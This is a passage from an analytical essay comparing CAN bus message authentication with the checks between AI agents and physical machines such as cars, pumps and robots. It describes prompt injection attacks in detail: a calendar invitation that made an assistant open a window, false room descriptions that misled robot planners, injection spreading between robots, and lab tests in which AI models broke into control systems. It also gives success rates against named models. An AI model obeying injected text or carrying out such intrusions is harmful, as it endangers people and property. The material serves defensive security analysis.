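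SecOC also requires carmakers to manage secret keys for as long as the car is on the road. Researchers have recovered authentication keys from some production cars. Van Herrewege and colleagues and Nürnberger and Rossow recommend different keys for each car, so that keys from one are useless in another. This complicates repairs. Under vatiCAN, a workshop that replaces an ECU also has to load the new key into every ECU that communicates with it. The workshop can do this through the diagnostic port, but then the ECUs need a way to reject an attacker's keys sent through the same port. Nürnberger and Rossow suggest signed updates, which are slow but rarely needed.

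Carmakers must comply with UN Regulation 155 to get new vehicle types approved. But neither the regulation nor ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes SecOC, so a carmaker may deal with forged messages through tags, gateways, monitoring or a combination, if it can justify its choice. This flexibility is sensible because tagging every window-switch message would be wasteful, but it also means that an approved car may not authenticate its braking messages.

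The regulation also affects companies that modify finished cars. In March 2026, CiA (2026) announced a workshop on one of its CAN standards to look for gaps in view of Regulation 155 and to clarify which responsibilities belong to the carmaker and which to the conversion company. A company that adds equipment to a car's bus may need keys for it, and each new node with a key could send forged messages with valid tags.

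Other machines that use CAN fall under different rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, but it does not cover vehicles that have their own EU cybersecurity rules, as CiA's *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and Controller Area Network (CAN)* explains.

### Would authentication have stopped the Jeep attack?

If the 2014 Jeep had used SecOC for all its steering, braking and engine messages, Miller and Valasek could still have taken over the head unit and installed their own firmware on its gateway chip, because neither step relied on forged CAN messages. Whether they could have controlled the brakes would have depended on which keys that chip held.

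If the chip had held no key for braking messages, the brake controller would have discarded the chip's forged requests. The attackers would have had to guess the tag for each message, which takes a month on average with a 28-bit tag and 100 guesses a second.

If all the ECUs had shared one key, the chip would have needed it to send or check even a harmless message, and the attackers' firmware could have used it to tag braking requests. Storing the key in protected memory would not have been enough, because firmware that can't read a key may still be able to use the hardware to compute a tag with it, unless the hardware allows that chip only to check tags.

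Separate keys for each type of message would have limited the damage, but designers would have had to choose carefully which ECUs got each key. For example, it would be safer not to give the key for speed messages to a radio that adjusts its volume to the car's speed. An attacker could use a radio with that key to forge the speed, which other ECUs may rely on to decide whether to accept parking and diagnostic commands. The radio can read the speed without a key because SecOC does not encrypt the data. It would ignore the tag and so could act on a false speed, but at worst this would make the music too loud.

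Diagnostic commands would have needed protection too, since Miller and Valasek used them to silence the ECUs that sent the genuine messages. AUTOSAR added secured diagnostic communication to SecOC in November 2016, a few months after Miller and Valasek presented their attacks at higher speeds.

Even if every message had been authenticated, the reprogrammed chip could have flooded the bus or caused enough errors to make healthy ECUs disconnect from it. The driver could then have lost automatic emergency braking, for example, although the attackers could not have triggered it.

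Code signing on the gateway chip would have been the simpler remedy for this attack. But if an attacker took control through a flaw in the chip's genuine firmware, only message authentication would still protect the brakes, as long as the compromised chip lacked the right key.

If the attacker takes over the camera ECU, the forged braking requests will have valid tags, because the ECU holds the key and has permission to request braking. The brake controller could then check a request only by its content, for example by comparing it with the car's speed or with a second sensor. Nürnberger and Rossow exclude such a takeover from their threat model because the attacker would already control the genuine sender.

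## What is checked between an AI agent's tool call and the machine

An AI agent that operates a machine is in much the same position as a camera ECU that holds the right key. The machine accepts the agent's commands because they come with valid credentials, but the credentials don't show why the agent issued a command. The path a command takes determines what its credentials prove.

### Nine hops from a request to a pump

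Suppose a technician at a water plant asks an agent to slow a pump by 10%. The model reads the request, and probably the pump's maintenance log, and produces a tool call containing the tool's name, the pump's number and the new speed. The agent's software sends this call to a tool server, which attaches a credential such as a password, an access token or a cryptographic key.

The command then goes through a gateway between the office network and the control network. Beyond the gateway, it travels in a field protocol, which the last controller uses to receive commands. That controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves. The PLC sets the speed of the pump's motor.

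The table shows what such a plant might check at each hop if the field protocol is Modbus, an old and simple industrial protocol.

| Hop | Sender identified | Permission checked | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | The technician, by a login | To use the agent | The person at the keyboard is the technician |
| Model | Nobody | None | The instructions in the text come from the technician |
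| Tool call | The agent's software, by a token | To use the tool server | The technician wants this call |
| Tool server | The technician's account | To use this tool | The pump number and the speed are right |
| Credential | The tool server | To send commands to the plant | The tool server is acting for someone entitled to ask |
| Gateway | The tool server | To send this kind of traffic | The content of the command |
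| Field protocol | Nobody | None | Every well-formed command is genuine |
| Controller | Nobody, unless it requires a password | Perhaps a limit on the speed | The sender had a right to send the command |
| Actuator | Nobody | None | The controller's output is correct |

After the technician logs in, the only identity checks are in the middle of the chain. The model receives the request and the maintenance log as one stream of text, and no key ties a sentence to the person who wrote it. At the other end, the PLC receives a command with no proof of its sender, as an ECU does on a CAN bus.

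The tool server often presents its own credential instead of the technician's, so the gateway can't identify the technician. If ten technicians use the same server, the gateway treats them as a single sender with the combined permissions of all ten. The tool server then has to refuse any request to change the pump's speed from a technician who may only read it.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The agent becomes one if text in the maintenance log misleads it into making a tool call, and the tool server becomes one when it carries out that call.

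### A signed command to a Tesla

Tesla owners can already let an AI agent operate some of their car's functions, and the checks between the agent and the car are fairly strong. Teslemetry, a subscription service, runs a tool server that connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to Tesla cars and home batteries. The server offers the agent every vehicle and energy command in Fleet API, Tesla's interface for outside apps.

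Before the first command, the owner normally gives three permissions, none of which is for a particular command. According to Tesla's *What is Fleet API?*, the owner decides which apps may see the car's data or send it commands, and can change this at any time. The owner also installs the app's "virtual key", which stores the app's public key in the car. Finally, the owner connects the agent to Teslemetry through an OAuth consent screen. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act for a user in another without learning the user's password.

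Suppose the owner asks the assistant to warm the cabin. The model chooses the tool, and the assistant's software sends the call to Teslemetry using the access the owner granted. Teslemetry signs the command with its own key "on your behalf" (Teslemetry, *Command signing*) and sends it to Tesla. Tesla checks that the app's access token covers the command and passes it to the car. The car checks the signature against the keys the owner has installed. If the signature is missing, the car does nothing (Tesla, *Vehicle Commands*).

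The signature is a tag made with a shared secret key, like those in SecOC. The documentation for Tesla's command software on pkg.go.dev (2024) calls "signer" a misnomer for this reason. The app and the car never send each other this 128-bit key. Each computes it from its own private key and the other's public key.

The idea works with small numbers too. Suppose both sides know the numbers 2 and 11, the app's private key is 3 and the car's is 4. Each side raises 2 to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11, which gives its public key:

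App: 2³ = 8, remainder 8

Car: 2⁴ = 16, remainder 5

Each side then raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key:

App: 5³ = 125, remainder 4

Car: 8⁴ = 4,096, remainder 4

Both now have the secret 4, although only 8 and 5 crossed the network. Anyone could find private keys this small by trying them all. Tesla uses the same principle on an elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, which makes such a search hopeless.

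This arrangement avoids SecOC's main weakness because only one app and one car share each secret, so no other receiver can use it to forge a command. The tag also covers an expiry time, one minute in the documentation's example, and the car uses other session data to reject replayed messages. The command stays readable as it passes through Tesla's systems because a proxy has to check it against the permissions the owner granted.

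The car can therefore verify that the command came from Teslemetry, unchanged and recently, but not who wanted it. If the owner asks the assistant to unlock the doors, every check passes. If the assistant unlocks the doors because of a sentence in an email it was summarising, Teslemetry gets the same call from the same account, Tesla gets the same token, and the car still finds the tag correct. A longer tag or a better algorithm would make no difference, because the command isn't forged.

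### What the signed commands can do

Tesla limits the damage mainly by restricting which commands an app can send. An app can lock and unlock the doors, open the trunk, set the temperature, schedule a software update and open a garage door, but Tesla offers no command for steering, braking or accelerating. A misled agent might still unlock the car and start it for a thief standing next to it, if the owner has enabled keyless driving.

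The horn and headlights respond to commands, and the charge port opens, only when the car is in park. These are plausibility checks based on the car's state, like the ones in the Ford and the Prius.

To close the windows on most Tesla models, the app must supply the user's location so that Tesla can ensure the user is near the car. But the location comes from the same software that sends the command, so it is about as reliable as a speed reading from a CAN bus that an attacker can write to.

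Tesla doesn't require signed commands for most business vehicles or for pre-2021 Model S and X cars. If a car has no virtual key installed, Teslemetry forwards the command unsigned. This may work if the car doesn't require a signature, in which case the access token is the main safeguard.

A hosted service also concentrates risk. Tesla asks each app's developer to publish a public key on the app's web domain, and Tesla's software lets an app use one private key for many cars. An attacker who took over such a service could probably send valid commands to every car paired with it, at least until owners or Tesla withdrew the app's access.

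The agent's own software could ask the owner to confirm each call, but that depends on how the tool server presents its tools. Teslemetry provides separate tools for common commands and a general tool that can send any command by name. If the owner approves the general tool for all future calls, that approval covers both heating a seat and unlocking the doors.

### Tool servers closer to the bus

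Other tool servers bypass the carmaker's systems and connect an agent directly to the vehicle's signals. One of them works with Eclipse Kuksa, open-source vehicle software in which a program called a databroker keeps the current value of each signal under a standard name. The server's entry in Glama's directory, *Kuksa MCP Server*, gives an example in which the databroker has 1,263 signals, 643 of which belong to actuators.

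An agent can write to the broker by setting a target for an actuator, such as a position for the windscreen wipers, or by publishing a value as though it were a sensor. Publishing sensor values may be more dangerous. If the agent publishes a false speed, every program that reads the speed from the broker may act on it, including one that uses the speed to decide whether a command is safe.

Access control is optional. The server can present an access token to the broker, but it has none by default, and the quick-start instructions launch the broker in a mode labelled "insecure". A token would identify the tool server, and all the people and agents using that server would share it. The server logs each call with its arguments and result, which helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't block any calls.

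These settings are normal for a developer's tool, and this one is only at version 0.1.0. It runs on the developer's own computer by default, and setting a target moves nothing unless the broker is connected to software that drives a real actuator. The risk is that someone installs a prototype in a vehicle without changing the defaults.

Glama's *MCP-CAN* describes a second server, which gives an agent access to a CAN bus. The bus is simulated unless the user selects a real interface. The agent's tools can capture and decode frames and follow a signal such as engine speed, but they can't send anything. The description mentions no access control and restricts the software to education and prototyping.

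Read-only tools offer real protection here, but only because the agent's list of tools includes none that send frames. On a real bus, a developer could add one without needing a key. Reading also carries a risk because the agent, like other receivers on the bus, cannot verify who sent a frame, so a forged frame could give it a false picture of the car. If the agent then issues a command through a properly authenticated route, the command will be valid even though it is based on false data.

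### Which industrial protocols check the sender

Factories, power grids and waterworks have used networked controllers for decades, and most of their protocols date from when designers worried more about faults than intruders. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) summarises three of these protocols. The table's information on Siemens S7 communication, the protocol of a widely used family of PLCs, comes from a US government warning described below.

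| Protocol | Does it authenticate commands? | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP | No | A device accepts commands from any program that can connect to it |
| DNP3 | Only with an optional extension | Operators rarely use the extension |
| Siemens S7 communication | Operators can set passwords and levels of write protection | Some controllers have only default or minimal settings |
| OPC UA | It supports signed messages | Operators often turn signing off to gain speed |

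Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is older than CAN, also has no message authentication. Unlike CAN frames, its commands name the device they are for, but they carry no proof of where they came from. DNP3's authentication extension has the receiver challenge the sender, which must answer using a secret key. OPC UA, from 2008, is the newest of the three protocols Sharif covers, and its case is the most discouraging because it includes authentication and operators still switch it off.

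The Siemens passwords restrict who may use the controller but, unlike a tag, do not protect individual commands. A password would still be a large improvement for a PLC that has neither.

Sharif works for a security company and is proposing a remedy, so the claims about how rarely operators use the existing options deserve some caution. Sharif also writes that attackers exploited missing message authentication in every major attack on industrial systems, and cites the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack as an example. But by Sharif's own description, those attackers got in through a compromised remote-access connection and deployed ransomware, which doesn't require forging commands to a controller.

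### Attackers with AI have started to look for these controllers

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were looking for controllers that are exposed to the internet, out of date or poorly protected. The attackers use AI to write their scripts and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. These scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program.

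The attackers targeted all the main S7 models, including controllers for safety functions. The most affected sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and testing their tools to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

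The NSA and FBI warning about hackers using AI-generated tools did not name a culprit. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that federal agencies had said in July that hackers linked to Iran were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, including Siemens. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time".

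The need for expertise had helped to protect cars too. Obscurity gives an unauthenticated controller some protection, but less when a model can turn public documentation into a working script.

The agencies also say that plant owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access. Even if a plant has carefully planned who should be able to send commands, others may be able to send them too. The same is true of a carmaker's plan for CAN identifiers.

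In October, Booz Allen, a US consulting and defence contractor, published laboratory tests in which AI models did the attacking themselves. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in all eight scenarios. They found their way through industrial systems they did not know, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. (Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies that time to moving the equipment as well, but Townsend gives it only for reaching the network.)

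Booz Allen ran the tests in an isolated laboratory, so the results can't show how often such attacks would succeed against a working plant with staff watching. But they show that a missing check in the field protocol matters even to a plant that never installs an AI agent, because the models in these tests broke in without permission to use the equipment.

### A proposal to sign the agent's commands

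Sharif proposes having each agent sign its commands and putting a gateway in front of the old controllers. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individual drafts have no formal standing at the IETF. Sharif submitted the current version on 26 August 2026, and it expires on 27 February 2027.

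Under the proposal, every agent has a "passport" signed by the plant's own certificate authority. The passport lists the agent's public key, owner, permitted actions and trust level, from 0 to 4. The gateway blocks agents at level 0. Level 1 agents can read sensors, level 3 agents can usually change settings, and safety-critical commands require level 4 and a key stored in hardware.

In one of Sharif's examples, a maintenance agent wants to lower a boiler's burner setting from 850°C to 780°C because the pressure is rising. The agent signs the command and sends it to the gateway with its passport. The gateway checks that the passport is genuine, current and not revoked, that the trust level is high enough, that the command is recent and not a repeat, and that the signature is correct. It then checks that this agent may change settings and that the new temperature is within a safe range. Sharif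 puts the total time at 1.87 milliseconds, of which the two signature checks take 1.6.

If the command passes every check, the gateway translates it into plain Modbus and sends it to the PLC. The main attraction is that the old controller needs no changes. But the connection between the gateway and the PLC is no more secure than before. A compromised computer on the PLC's side of the gateway can still send the PLC commands directly, and so can an attacker who takes over the gateway, as attackers did with the gateways in the Jeep and the Tesla Model S. Sharif acknowledges the risk of a compromised gateway and suggests that two gateways verify the more safety-critical commands.

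The proposal would deal well with an unknown agent. In another example, a compromised agent with a self-signed passport tries to open a safety valve, and the gateway refuses because the agent has only level 1. A harder case, which Sharif also lists as a threat, is a legitimate agent subverted through prompt injection, because it would have a genuine passport and sign its commands correctly.

If the boiler agent requests the wrong temperature because of a misleading maintenance log, the command still passes the checks on the agent's identity, its permission to change settings and the command's freshness. Only the limit on the value could stop it, and that limit allows any temperature inside the safe range. The agent also sends its reason and the pressure it measured, but the gateway does not compare that pressure with a sensor reading. Such a plausibility check would probably protect better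 against a misled agent than either of the signatures.

Sharif limits how many changes an agent can make per minute and would have all gateways block a revoked agent within a second, which helps once somebody has noticed the problem.

Sharif also argues that signing would have prevented the 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. By Sharif's account, an attacker remotely used an operator's control screen to raise a chemical to a dangerous level. Signing seems unlikely to have stopped this, because if the plant had given the operator's computer a key, that computer would have signed the attacker's commands as well as the operator's. The gateway would also sit between the office and control networks, so commands from a control screen to a nearby PLC might never pass through it.

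### Where the assumption behind CAN survives

A CAN receiver accepts messages from any device that can transmit on the bus. A PLC that accepts plain Modbus and a Kuksa broker without access control also don't check who is sending, so any program that reaches the network could send the same commands as an AI agent. The remedies are largely those from the previous section: authentication if the device supports it, and otherwise a gateway with protected software.

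If a Tesla requires signed commands, someone who can reach it over a network still needs a key the owner has installed, so a request like the one that opened the Jeep's head unit would fail. This protection ends at the computer that checks the command's authentication tag. If that computer passes the command to a door lock over a classical CAN bus, the final message is as easy to forge as any other on that bus.

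The Tesla replaces the old assumption with inherited credentials. The car accepts Teslemetry's commands because the owner installed a key, and Teslemetry accepts the agent's calls because the owner clicked through a consent screen. The agent's commands therefore carry the owner's authority, though the owner reviews none of them. Because the agent acts on text it has read, an attacker who can influence that text doesn't need a key to send the car commands.

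This is still much better than CAN. The owner can revoke the app's access, while CAN provides no way to revoke a compromised radio's ability to send frames. There are also fewer possible attackers if the agent reads only what its owner writes. If it also reads email and web pages, it takes in text from nearly anyone, and no later check can determine whose words led to the command.

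## How untrusted text can become a physical command

Most programs can display text without following the instructions in it. An email program, for example, can show a request for money without sending any. But an AI agent has to read text to decide what to do, and the same model that reads a maintenance log also chooses the next tool call.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of any tools into a single sequence of tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only special markers distinguish these parts. The model processes all the parts in the same way.

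Suppose the pump's maintenance log contains an instruction to run the pump at full speed. A marker labels the log as tool output, and training makes the model less likely to obey text with that label. But the model predicts each token from everything before it, including both the marker and the instruction, and no separate mechanism stops the instruction from leading to a tool call.

Researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker only has to write something the agent will read later and never communicates with it directly.

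### Databases, deputies and telephones

Programmers have met a similar problem in databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's name into an SQL command, a visitor can enter a "name" that contains another command, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately so that the database never treats the name as a command.

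David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers who expect a remedy like the one for SQL injection will be disappointed. Programmers can enforce a separation between commands and data in a database because the engine handles the two differently. They cannot do this in a language model, which only predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give priority to instructions, or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

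David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking, but a language model can't do this reliably. David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call. A system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

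The telephone network offers an older comparison. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how callers in the 1960s could make free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a certain tone into them, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. The trick worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the callers' voices.

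AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but this only gave the callers extra work, as the Jeep's more complicated checksum did for Miller and Valasek. A new signalling system, SS7, fixed the problem by sending control signals on a separate channel. It became standard in the 1980s, and after that the switches ignored any tone a caller played.

Schneier doubts that engineers can split a language model in the same way, because its usefulness depends on letting the input change what it does. A technician might ask the pump agent to follow the manufacturer's latest service notice. The notice is outside text, but the agent has to take instructions from it to do the job. If the notice also includes an instruction to turn off an alarm, the agent has to judge whether this is part of the job, because no marker in the text can show whether it is.

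This evidence does not prove that a secure model is impossible. David C writes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and a later essay, Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), says of a model immune to it, "We honestly don't know if it's possible". But the way current models work and the long run of successful attacks are reason enough not to connect one directly to a dangerous machine.

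### A calendar invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that such an attack could move physical objects in a real home. The researchers targeted Google's Gemini-based assistants, which could read a user's email and calendar and control home devices. They used only their own accounts and devices.

In the home attacks, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim later asks the assistant about upcoming events, the assistant's calendar component fetches the titles and passes them to a central model, which plans the work and calls the other components. The attacker's text is now in the conversation. Soon afterwards, the central model calls the home-control component to open a window, although the victim never mentioned the window.

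Google had tried to isolate these parts from each other by letting only the central model start another part and by keeping each part's working text private. But the calendar part had to report its results to the central model so that the user could get an answer, and the attack travelled in those results. A car's gateway has the same problem, because it has to pass some messages between networks and an attack can travel in those messages.

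The researchers describe 14 attack scenarios in five classes:

- *Short-term context poisoning* affects one conversation, for example by making the assistant insult the user.
- *Long-term memory poisoning* plants false information in what the assistant remembers between conversations.
- *Tool misuse* turns a tool against its user, as when the calendar tool deletes a meeting.
- *Automatic agent invocation* starts a different part of the assistant, such as home control.
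- *Automatic app invocation* opens other apps on the phone, such as a video call that shows the user to the attacker.

(They did not carry out every scenario in full. For false information in memory they relied on another researcher's demonstration, and they describe a self-spreading email attack as something an attacker could build from their work.)

To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted the method in the car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For the window, the scores were 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation time (under a day) and 2 for the victim's part in it (an everyday question):

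(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". An open window can let in a burglar or a camera, so the researchers rated its impact "critical", and the overall risk was also critical.

| Threats | Risk at first | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, filming the user, stealing emails, self-spreading attack | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing, stealing calendar entries | Very high | Medium |
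| Turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, abusive messages | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False information in memory | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high to critical. The table puts 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. They probably counted the video attack twice because they carried it out through both a calendar invitation and an email. That would make the count 11 of 15, or 73%.

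The lower ratings assume five defences that the researchers propose, such as asking the user to confirm an action after the assistant has read outside text. The researchers estimate that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. The six scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17.

That is only just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would rise to 1.33, the attack would count as "moderately likely", and the six medium risks would go back to high. The reassessment depends heavily on a guess about how long skilled attackers need to prepare, and AI tools are shortening that time.

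The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google says it responded with more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of suspicious links and better detection of injected instructions. It tested these measures against the original attacks and many variations, and released them to all users before the paper came out. The measures overlap with the researchers' five but are not the same, so the right-hand column does not measure Google's product.

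Nassi and colleagues hoped to change the industry's opinion of such attacks, as the 2015 Jeep attack and the two academic car studies before it had done for connected cars. The researchers needed neither the special expertise nor the expensive hardware that many companies thought an attack on an AI product required. Their victims were easier to protect than Jeep owners, because Google could change its own servers at once, without a recall.

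### What robots did with false information

A smart window opens on a single command, but a robot has to turn a plan into a series of movements, and the plan can fail because an object is out of reach or a cupboard is closed. Two studies from August 2026 measured how often an attack still succeeds at this step.

In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed facts in the text that describes the robot's surroundings, such as where an object is or what it can be used for. They gave the model no instructions and left the user's request unchanged. In one simulation, the user asked for bread and the robot picked up a tomato.

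They tested three language models as planners in three simulated environments. The table gives averages over the tasks each system could complete when nobody interfered.

| Planning model | Adopted the attacker's goal | Achieved it in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

About half of the attacks thus failed after the planner had accepted the false information, because the plans were poor or included an action the simulated robot could not perform. A more capable robot would probably carry out more of these plans.

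The study also tested ordinary injected commands, and the two kinds of attack had very different results in one environment, a simulated home called AI2-THOR. GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in only 6.7% of cases when it came as a command, but in 47.6% when it came as false facts. The figures for Qwen-3.6-Plus were 5.8% and 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly adopted the goal in both cases. Training a model to ignore commands in outside text evidently does not teach it to doubt false statements there. A planner can't plan without believing most of what it reads about its surroundings.

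Liu and colleagues also ran one demonstration with a real humanoid robot. It was supposed to walk a set route and return to its starting point, but false information made it leave the route and walk towards a computer. The researchers typed in the description of the room by hand because the planner did not receive images from the robot. In all their tests, they assumed that an attacker could already change a few entries in this description. Like the laptop cable in the early car experiments, this assumption gave the attacker access from the start, and researchers still have to show how an attacker would gain it.

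*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested attacks on up to three robots in a simulated kitchen, where one small model, GPT-4o-mini, chose all the robots' actions. The attacker wanted a robot to break a mug and an egg, or to shut a knife in a microwave. The injected text appeared either in the task or among the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. The researchers added the notice directly as text, so such attacks would probably be less successful with a real camera that misread some of the words.

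In 80 runs with one robot, the robot did at least part of what the attacker wanted in 54. In ten of those it also finished its proper task, so a supervisor who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing. The robot ignored the attack and completed its task in six runs. In the remaining 20 it completed neither the attacker's task nor its own, often because the text had led the model to treat its own task as impossible.

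The simulator hardly ever blocked an action the model chose. On average, the robot attempted only two percentage points more of the attacker's actions than it completed. Breaking a mug is simple, which may explain why so many more of the attempted actions succeeded here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The four steps with the knife and the microwave were harder. When the attacker's text came through the observations, the robot completed an average of 15% of those steps, compared with 63% of the simpler goal for the same kinds of text.

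The attack could also spread from one robot to another. The model received both robots' observations in one sequence, with the first robot's before the second's. When the researchers put the hostile text among the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the attack in all five runs. The attack never spread from the second robot to the first, apparently because the model had already generated the first robot's action before the hostile text could affect it.

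Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in five out of five runs. The researchers then wrote a new text that reached the second robot through the robots' shared memory in one run out of five. These samples are very small, and when the researchers repeated the first test, the second robot joined in 60% of the time instead of 100%.

### How often current models give in

GPT-4o-mini was an old and weak model by 2026, and newer models resist prompt injection much better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Hofer and colleagues used another AI model to write and refine attacks on agents that handled email, bank accounts, travel bookings and chat. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but about 5% of the time against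 GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models worked poorly on GPT-5, so an attacker would need to develop them on the target model itself.

An attacker can usually try more than once, however. At least one of four attempts on GPT-5 succeeded in 30% of cases. (Four attempts at 5% each could give 20% at most, so the 5% must be a rough figure.)

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attacker wrote to it directly, but it failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second route is the one that matters for a machine whose agent reads logs and sensor reports.

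VentureBeat reports an even larger contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt success rate fell to 57.1%.

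About a fifth of the attackers never succeeded in those 200 attempts, although practically all of them would have if each attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, which is encouraging for anyone who builds an agent with a narrow job. But these figures are a poor guide to what a factory should expect, because the newest predate the best models of late 2026 and none comes from an agent that controls machinery.

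Even the good results are weak by the standards of message authentication. A random guess at SecOC's 24-bit tag has a one in 16.8 million chance of being right. An injection success rate of one in 1,000 would be far lower than GPT-5's in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, yet an attacker who sent 10,000 invitations could still expect about ten successes. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending more invitations takes almost no extra effort.

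### Where the comparison with CAN holds

A model's input is a shared channel, like a CAN bus. All text that reaches the agent goes into the same sequence, and if the agent reads email or web pages, its designers can't list in advance everyone who might write that text. In the two-robot experiment, text meant for one robot steered the other because both robots' observations went into one sequence.

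The model also acts on content without proof of its source. The markers in the sequence work much like CAN identifiers, though they are somewhat more trustworthy because the agent's own software writes them. But they may not affect what the model does. In experiments by Nagaraja and colleagues, the robot completed 20% of the attacker's actions when a plain hostile instruction appeared in the observations and 50% when it appeared in the task. When the researchers presented the instruction as an official order or a safety notice, its location made little difference.

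In both cases, the attacker uses another component's privileges. The sender of a calendar invitation has no permission to open the victim's window, but the assistant does, and the home-control system accepts its command as genuine. In the Jeep, the attackers used the gateway chip in the same way, because it could send messages on the CAN bus.

False information is also dangerous on both channels. A false description of a room made a robot choose the wrong object, much as forged speed messages helped remove the Prius's speed limit on steering commands.

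### Where it breaks down

An ECU acts on any well-formed frame within its limits, but a model can refuse, and good models refuse most attacks. This defence is more general than any ECU's, because a model can recognise that a calendar entry should not open windows even if no programmer wrote a rule against it.

But a model's refusals are less predictable than an ECU's. If an ECU refuses a parking request at 60 mph, an engineer can check its program and know that it will refuse the next one. A model may refuse a text today and obey it tomorrow, or obey the same request when it is worded differently. Even 100 refusals in a row, in independent trials, show only that the true failure rate is probably below about 3%, which is far too weak an assurance for a command that could injure someone.

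Prompt injection also requires different skills from car hacking, because it uses ordinary language. Miller and Valasek had to work out message formats, checksums and the software of individual ECUs, and most of that work applied to only one model of car. Nassi and colleagues judged that someone with a bachelor's degree in computing could prepare their prompt injection attacks in less than a day.

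The most important difference is that an authentication tag on each message would stop an outsider's forgeries on a CAN bus, but tagging every text an agent reads would not keep hostile text from the model. Tags would work on the bus because each type of message has very few legitimate senders, and they are entitled to send it. A valid tag on a calendar invitation would prove which account sent it, but the invitation's title could still be hostile. The sender might even be the victim's coworker or former partner, and Nassi and colleagues consider such attackers likely.

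A maintenance log raises the same problem. If a contractor typed a hostile line into the log, the plant's own computer could still sign it, and the signature would be valid. Signing commands further down the chain doesn't help either, as the boiler agent example showed. A valid signature doesn't establish that the author is authorized to give the order. Software could keep a list of who may order what, but the model mixes all the authors' words before it produces a command, and the command doesn't show whose words caused it.

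An authentication tag would still reveal the change if an attacker altered a robot's description of the room on its way from the camera software to the planner. It would not help if the camera software had misread a misleading sign, because the software would attach a valid tag to the incorrect description.

### Mistakes without an attacker

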